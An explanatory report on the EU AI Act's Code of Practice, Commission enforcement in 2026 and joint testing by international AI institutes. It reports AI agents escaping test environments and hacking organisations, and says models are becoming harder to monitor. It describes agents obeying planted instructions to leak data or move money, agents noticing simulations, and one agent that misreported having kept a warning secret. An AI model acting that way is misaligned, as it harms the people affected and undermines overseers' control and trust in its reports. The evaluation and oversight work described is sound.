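In the Model Report, the company explains its decision to the Office. The report describes the model, the tests, the results and the safeguards. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

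For each relevant evaluation, Calanque must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers gave the model and how it responded, and the Office can ask for more. These examples help the Office's staff notice badly designed tests that they would miss in a table of scores. Calanque may remove material from the report only if national security law requires it.

If the Office thinks Calanque is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days after release. The company must then send an interim version straight away with its reasons for going ahead. In either case, the Office may not see the complete test results until the public already has the model. The public usually sees less than the Office, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

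Calanque has to update the report if something seriously weakens its case for release. If the model is among Calanque's most capable, Calanque must send a new version at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

#### Monitoring and incidents

After release, Calanque collects complaints, watches for misuse and gives enough independent evaluators free access to the model. These evaluators can be different from those who tested it before release. They may publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It also needs evaluators' permission to train a model on their tests.

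If the model contributes to a serious incident, Calanque must send the Office a first report within a fixed time:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or an escape by the model itself
- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

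The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If a criminal used Calanque's model to break into a hospital, the company would have five days to report it. It would then have to update the Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because a company that does not look hard may learn of its model's role late, the Code also requires companies to check police and press reports, social media and incident databases.

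### Who signed, and what the others must do

By 9 September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies whose models probably fall outside the safety chapter.

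Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the code of practice. It announced its refusal in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the list of signatories.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties. They must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its practices with the Code's and explains the differences. The Code is likely to influence even companies that rejected it, because the Office will use it as a reference.

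Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission concentrates on whether a signatory follows the Code, while other companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine if the company has kept its commitments. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Code is meant as an interim measure until European technical standards are available, and providers that follow those standards will benefit from a presumption of conformity.

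### The dispute over self-testing

Calanque wrote the risk tiers, ran most of the tests, chose the outside evaluator and decided to release its own model. Critics who want stricter rules see a conflict of interest at every stage. The Future Society and other groups raised a similar concern in their open letter.

An early draft of the Code gave the AI Office a larger role in testing. It called for enough independent testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The final version keeps the outside evaluators, with the two exceptions, but the Office normally receives reports instead of testing models before release.

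Other critics think the Code is already too demanding. Meta objected that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some basis in the text. Signatories promise methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. A company cannot easily know in advance whether its tests meet a standard that changes as research advances. The requirement could be especially hard on smaller providers if the compute threshold covers hundreds of models, as the drafters expect, though the Code lets small companies write less detailed reports.

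Meta's second complaint is weaker when it comes to testing. Article 55 itself requires state-of-the-art evaluation and red teaming, and complying would be difficult without something like the Code's procedures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A company that rejects the Code still has to meet that expectation, but with less guidance.

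There are also practical reasons to let providers do most of the testing. They have the computing power, they know how they built the model, and they can test it throughout training. Sending a version of the model without safeguards to many outside organisations would create more opportunities for theft. The Office's safety unit, with fewer than 40 people, could not examine every new version of every leading model. The chapter's drafters wanted the unit to have 100 people. They also wanted a protected channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people to know that a company left a bad result out of its report.

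The dispute depends partly on how much the Office can learn from documents. If Calanque had reported only its first cyber test, the five random samples would have been genuine and would have shown a model that refused to attack anything. An experienced evaluator would probably have asked why the testers had kept the safeguards on and provided no hacking tools, but a reader without that experience might have accepted the result. If Calanque's answers did not satisfy the Office, it could ask for more samples, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order its own evaluation.

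## The first enforcement steps against model providers in 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise companies that ignored them. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent a first round of requests to AI companies in August. In November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations.

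The powers run roughly from a warning to a fine:

| Article | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office to a risky model | None reported |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and answers | Requests in August and November |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself | None reported |
| 93 | The Commission can tell a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw a model | None reported |
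| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider | None reported |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. For example, it can ask questions without an alert, and it can fine a company for not answering even if it has not tested the company's model.

### Alerts and complaints

Under Article 88, the Commission entrusts enforcement of the rules on models to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks, according to SpringLex (2024), a site that reproduces EU law.

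The Scientific Panel can prompt an inquiry by sending the Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. At least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31. The Commission may then use its powers but is not required to.

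Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain about its provider, and the Office has opened a channel for them. It has also launched a secure tool for whistleblowers, which the Code of Practice's safety-chapter drafters had wanted. Anyone can complain through a third tool, but it covers only the AI systems the Office supervises, according to the European Commission. A member of the public could use it to complain about ChatGPT, but not about its underlying model.

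### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that providers must keep, along with anything else it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, as it may before an evaluation or an order.

Calanque, the invented company in Marseille, might have told the Office only about the cyber test that its model failed. The Office could demand the records of all its cyber tests. If Calanque then left out the test run without safeguards, it would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, even if the model turned out to be safe.

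### The Commission's own evaluations

If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that the answers were insufficient. It must consult the AI Board in both cases. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, or through other means, including source code.

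The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, describes much deeper access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its parameters) and for access to the computers that run it. Its testers may get every level of access that the company's own employees have, and possibly more. The company must not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI have no right to this kind of access.

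The Commission can also make Calanque switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission invited comments on a draft of these rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The law firm CMS (2026) noted how broad the access could be. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the final version took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power to evaluate models did.

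The Office's safety unit is small, so the Commission will probably need to appoint independent experts for some of the work. It can pick members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose others through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI provider in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the best candidates may have worked for a developer recently, because few people have the skills and the Code of Practice requires developers to hire outside evaluators.

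### Orders and fines

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This power does not extend to Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", but it would find this hard to defend in court without strong evidence.

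A company can instead offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

The procedural rules also allow urgent interim measures. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, for example, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, with only initial evidence of an infringement. A company that received such an order might argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in procedural rules and needed a clearer basis in the Act.

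Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Calanque had a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can impose a fine for four kinds of conduct, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently:

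- breaking the Act's rules on models
- ignoring a request for information or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file. If the company challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

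The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years, so the Commission loses little legally by starting slowly.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August.

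One set of requests covered safety and security and, according to Virkkunen, went to the largest companies, though the Commission has not published their names. The Commission asked them how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The question about outside experts is a good starting point because the Code lets a provider choose its own evaluator and, in two cases, do without one.

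The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they complied with copyright law. Some of these companies may not have broken any rule yet, since providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Borak instead gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects together, with companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

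The Office called each letter a "Simple request for information", which raised the question of whether companies had to answer. The confusion comes from the separate rules on AI systems. Under those rules, a company can decline to answer a simple request about a system the Office supervises, as Mondaq explains, and risks a fine only if it replies with false information.

For models, the law has only one kind of request. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The companies therefore had to answer, whatever the letter was called. Article 91 may have added to the doubt, because it requires the letter to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but not about fines for failing to answer.

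The large companies did reply. In November, Virkkunen said that the Office was still analysing their answers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the questions of November

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during its own cybersecurity tests.

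Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the hacks before they told the public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). As of 31 July, the officials had not decided whether to follow up formally.

More incidents came to light over the following weeks. On 9 October, Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel and spoke of agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

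On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. Press reports also mention requests to the two companies in October. These may have been a separate round, but the subjects Punto Informatico lists match those of the August requests.

According to a Commission spokesperson whose comments Uuk summarised, the November questions asked:

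- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The last question matters because much of the Code depends on monitoring. Developers watch what a model does and often read the reasoning it writes as it works. If that text becomes less informative, or the model acts too fast for people to follow, a company could miss the early signs of an escape and therefore not report them.

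Virkkunen suggested that this was already happening. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a company discovers or suspects an incident, so such a company could report very late without missing a deadline.

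### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official partly agreed, telling the press that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face". Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

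Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would have to show what effect the attack had in Europe. This is probably one reason it asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

Officials may also be able to argue that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research. People familiar with the matter said this was possible even though the Act exempts some research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Article 55 gives the argument some support because it requires providers to deal with risks that arise during a model's development as well as its use. The argument would work best against a company whose escaped model was already on sale in the EU. A company whose model had never been on the market could reply that it had no duties for that model yet.

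### What the Commission had done by December

In early December 2026, a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had therefore not opened a formal case against either company or fined them. Some news reports had called the requests an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but formal proceedings under Article 101 are a separate step.

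The statement also implies that the Office had not evaluated either company's models under Article 92, and therefore that ENISA's testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 was not an Article 92 evaluation. Before August, another spokesperson had promised that the Commission would use its new powers to get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

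There is also no sign that the Office has evaluated any other company's model. It would have had to consult the AI Board, and Uuk's summary of the Board's November meeting does not mention a consultation. A short summary could leave out something confidential, so this is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's statement.

Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, although it might wait until January. Opening a case would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement, and it could close the case without a fine.

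### The dispute over how hard to enforce

Researchers and campaign groups want the Commission to move faster. In their July letter, reported by Soares, they argued that the rules would lose credibility unless the Commission was willing to impose penalties. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow the requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported them.

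Virkkunen's own remarks are perhaps the best argument for going further. A company that does not know what its agents did cannot tell the Commission, even if it wants to cooperate. An Article 92 evaluation could show how readily a model breaks out of a test and whether the company's monitoring detects it, though not how many incidents had happened.

The Commission prefers to begin by talking to providers. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with them. According to the European Commission, the Office had held technical talks with providers throughout the year before it could enforce the rules. Mätzler, whose firm dealt with the Office in that period, called its approach very cooperative. The second set of August requests went only to companies that had stayed out of such talks, so taking part already brought some benefit.

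Dialogue can fix a problem in weeks, while a contested fine could take years to get through the courts. Companies may also share more information when they do not expect a penalty. But the talks are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has changed its practices or only promised to. Binding commitments would be a reasonable middle course, especially if the Commission published them.

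Virkkunen said in Lisbon that "the first actions are always requests for information," but she has not ruled out tougher measures, including investigations by the Commission.

Industry is divided over enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code and answered the Commission's questions, and Meta's main complaint was about the Code itself. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised the EU for staying silent after the Hugging Face attack. Few small companies train models with systemic risk, so the Alliance's members have less to fear from the strictest rules, and they may depend on larger companies' models being safe.

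The American government's objection is political. Trump charges that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies, and formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would give him two new examples. The EU will find the charge hard to avoid because most leading developers are American. But the August requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia, and Virkkunen pointed out that several US states were investigating too.

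The EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, the Financial Times reported. Commission President von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the rules with Congress. A fine against an American developer could make those talks harder, but the EU would also struggle to persuade others to adopt rules it did not enforce itself.

Even if the Commission decided to use all its powers, it would be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's two enforcement units had 72 in July 2026. Thoroughly evaluating one model would take some of them away from checking other providers' reports and replies, so the Commission would have to choose its first model carefully.

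## Joint testing and shared tasks with the UK and US institutes

J-AISI is as short of evaluators as the Commission is, and sharing the work is one way to cope. J-AISI, the AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI all belong to an international group of government testing bodies ("the Network"). Its members have tested models together since 2024 and published their first common guidance in 2026.

### The Network and its ten members

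The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, with founding the Network. The members signed a mission statement and reviewed the results of a first joint test. Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) also reports more than $11 million in funding for research into AI-generated content.

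The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Commission represents the EU through the AI Office. France also has its own seat, held by its national evaluation institute, INESIA. In the 2025 tests, INESIA analysed how models behave in French, and the AI Office ran cybersecurity tests.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from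 name*, pointed out that the new name omits the word "safety". The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names that year, while J-AISI still uses it.

The official explanation does not cover why the Network dropped "safety" from its name. American policy is a likely reason, since the Commerce Department had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST describes CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Measurement is also easier for the members to agree on. An EU regulator and an American centre ordered to resist foreign regulation can both want accurate tests, even if they disagree about what governments should do with the results.

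The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. In practice this has meant organising discussions and drafting documents. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* said that, as coordinator in 2026, the institute would lead the work of turning members' shared lessons into detailed guidance. Neither announcement gives the UK authority over what other members test.

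### The joint tests at a glance

| Test | Published | Who led it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | One |
| Safeguards in ten languages | February and June 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Two |
| AI agents | July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | Two for each subject |
| Data leaks by agents | June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea, outside the Network | Three |

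The pilot took place before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept", meant to find out how several governments could test one model together. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 test. It stayed in the Network, as its role in San Diego shows.

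### Ten languages, two models

The multilingual test checked whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as they do in English. Every member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes except the United States took part. The network released a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), at a meeting in Paris in February, naming Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders. The full report came out in June, and Vij, Chua and colleagues republished it the following January as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

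The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). Some of the privacy prompts came from the safety dataset of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The members then produced more than 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set.

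Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the setup affected the results. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language graded it too. If the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, but none were more than about 10 to 15% behind. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

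The models were not always safest in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14% lower. A company that tested only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's safety in other languages.

### When the automatic grader is wrong

The members cared more about the method than about the scores. The most useful finding is that the grading model's judgments differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

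Suppose that people accept 70 out of 100 Japanese answers and the grading model's verdicts differ from theirs on 19. The reported score would be 89% if all the grading model's mistakes were lenient and 51% if they were all strict. A tester who relied on the grading model alone could not tell a fairly safe model from a poor one.

The grading model and the human grader disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The model often missed this and accepted the answer. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample needed. The model accepted it, and the human grader did not.

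J-AISI's evaluation guide advises companies not to rely on such tools alone, and the Japanese figure shows why. Human graders are not a perfect standard either. Vij and colleagues report that graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had only a few graders.

Translation caused other problems. Canada's testers graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. The report recommends adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them word for word. It also recommends running each test several times, since the published results come from a single run in each language.

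### Agents that leak secrets or commit fraud

The same nine members took part in the July 2025 test, which covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest exercise the members had run. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader alongside Singapore and the UK, but the report itself puts Singapore in charge of the tests on leaks and fraud and UK AISI in charge of those on cybersecurity. It credits Japan with the narrower role of helping to check Singapore's grading of the English results. Each institute graded the results in its own languages.

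To test for leaks and fraud, the members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The rest were ordinary jobs with a trap in them, such as posting tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

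People graded each agent's full record, including its reasoning and every use of a tool. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Even the weakest category in the multilingual chat test had scored higher. The models and tasks differed, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model that is safe in conversation may still act unsafely as an agent.

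The 54% of cases behind a 46% pass rate that count as failures can include refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools, as well as doing something dangerous. In English, the agent failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks, chance could move a score near 46% by about eight percentage points either way, which is at least as large as many of the differences between languages.

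An agent can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. On the leak tasks, one agent passed about 8% more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers looked at the records and concluded that the agent was worse at following the hidden instructions and using the tools in Farsi, not more cautious. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Two other models graded the agents, and they did worse than the grader in the chat test. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and in one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

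Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One applied for a US social security number under a made-up identity, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether the agent would have refused if it had believed the application was real.

### The AI Office's part in the cybersecurity tests

UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's part as a contribution of "deep technical expertise". The exercise shows that the Office could run tests on agents a year before the Commission gained the power to evaluate a company's model. The task was easier than an evaluation under the AI Act would be, because the models were open and the tests already existed.

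The three bodies gave two models two sets of hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 puzzles at a professional level, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. The models attempted each puzzle ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

Most of the settings hardly affected the results. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and the choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting. One model, labelled E, used up its whole token allowance on about 81% of the Cybench puzzles it failed, but doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes because the model had been wasting its tokens on approaches that did not work.

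The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F's performance hardly changed. The list of key findings at the end reverses the two models, apparently by mistake.

The records also revealed faults in the tests. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which spoiled four of one agent's ten attempts. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A better model could have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the models could do. A regulator relying on such a test could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was harmless.

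### The same tasks on two test systems

In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published their own test, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026). It followed up a problem from the Network's agent test, in which agents had mishandled sensitive data without being attacked. Neither J-AISI nor the AI Office took part, but the findings are directly relevant to how far one institute can rely on another's results.

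The two institutes agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. They used the same three models, the same grading questions and the same grading model. Each then built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model.

On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's system, but in only 35.0% on South Korea's. The same model handled data most safely on both systems, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

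Differences between institutes' results are a problem for any rule that depends on a score. Calanque, the invented company in Marseille, decided that its model needed extra protection if the model completed a quarter of the simulated attacks. If two careful institutes' scores can differ by more than 20 percentage points, one might put the model below that limit and the other above it.

The institutes also scored correctness and safety separately, which avoids some of the confusion in the earlier agent test. In one South Korean task, the models met at least 97% of the task requirements but handled the data with complete safety in only 10% of runs. If an agent never reached the step where it could leak something, the testers left that safety question out of the score and recorded how often this happened. In one refund case, an agent told the customer about an internal risk warning and then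 reported that it had kept the warning secret.

### What the joint tests leave open

Readers can learn little about the safety of any particular model from the joint tests. The members hid the models' names in the scores, and in the agent test they did not name the models at all. Buyers and officials cannot act on a score without knowing which model received it. But hiding the names made cooperation easier, especially with a regulator in the group. The multilingual test included a model from Mistral and one from Google, two companies whose models the AI Office now supervises.

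The multilingual test measured whether models gave harmful answers to fairly ordinary prompts, not whether an expert with time and good tools could use a model to make a weapon. The cybersecurity tests came closer to measuring dangerous ability, but they used two open models from 2025, and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack a year later were far more capable. The tests also do not show how a model behaves inside a finished product, which may have its own filters and limits.

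### From test reports to common guidance

In February 2026 the members published guidance based on these lessons, setting out eight points of agreement. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, and check the records for errors. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and put the main findings in words that policymakers can understand. The test conditions should suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

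The members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or on how much evaluators should publish when the details might help an attacker. They also had no settled method for testing whole AI systems rather than models, although most of J-AISI's guides are about testing systems.

The first full guidance document followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's four parts, which cover choosing the aim and the test, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and running the test and keeping records. The guidance applies to automated tests, in which software scores each answer, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry,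 Science and Resources.

The Network (NAAIMES, 2026) wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators and based it mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to hire such evaluators, whose methods should be state of the art. The Commission could reasonably treat the Network's guidance as evidence of what counts as state of the art, though the guidance doesn't oblige it to. If it did, a voluntary American document would help define a European legal duty, which would be odd given CAISI's instructions to resist foreign regulation.

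Some Network members have also written about the open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of ISED, the country's industry ministry, lists the AI Office's safety unit and the French and Singaporean institutes as authors in the series. The Network plans to write about agents next.

### Signed agreements, completed work and intentions

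In May 2026 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI, in addition to the one it already had with Anthropic. A Japanese press account of J-AISI's work reproduces the list of international activities since November 2024 from the institute's website, which includes no signed agreement with UK AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. The list starts nine months after J-AISI opened and mainly records public events, so it could easily omit an earlier agreement or routine contacts between staff.

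J-AISI took part in both 2025 joint tests with the British institute. With the United States, it has compared the two countries' guidance and translated NIST's risk framework. J-AISI's founding tasks specifically mention cooperation with the British and American institutes, but this describes a purpose and is not an agreement.

The AI Office's clearest completed work with UK AISI is the cybersecurity test, which the two ran with Australia. CAISI did not take part, though its programmers wrote the version of Cybench that the others used. The AI Office and J-AISI contributed to the same two reports but apparently did little of the work together. In the agent test, the Office ran hacking puzzles while J-AISI graded Japanese answers. The Commission described its role as that of a Network member, so the test does not show a separate agreement with the UK or Japan.

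J-AISI's newest direct tie is with South Korea. On 8 and 9 October 2026, the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with about 30 of their researchers and engineers. The South Koreans presented their work on red teaming with images and sound as well as text. J-AISI could learn from this, since its own red-teaming guide works through a text-based example.

The Japanese presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Eight groups are working on subjects including bias, false information, leaks, jailbreaking and agents. Japan and South Korea both need tests that work in their own languages, and the joint tests had found weak jailbreak safeguards in both Japanese and Korean.

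The institutes described the workshop as a basis for continued information sharing. J-AISI's announcement did not mention a signed text, a joint test or a date for the next meeting. Any cooperation beyond the completed workshop is therefore still an intention.

### Five tasks, four bodies

| Task | J-AISI | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing methods | Guides, tools and Japanese benchmarks | Tests for general-purpose models, partly through contractors | Its own tests and the Inspect software | Benchmark methods and test code |
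| Testing unreleased models | Only if the developer agrees; test facility planned | No routine testing before release | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Writing guidance | For companies that build or use AI systems | For providers, on complying with the AI Act | For evaluators, and as the Network's coordinator | For evaluators and American industry |
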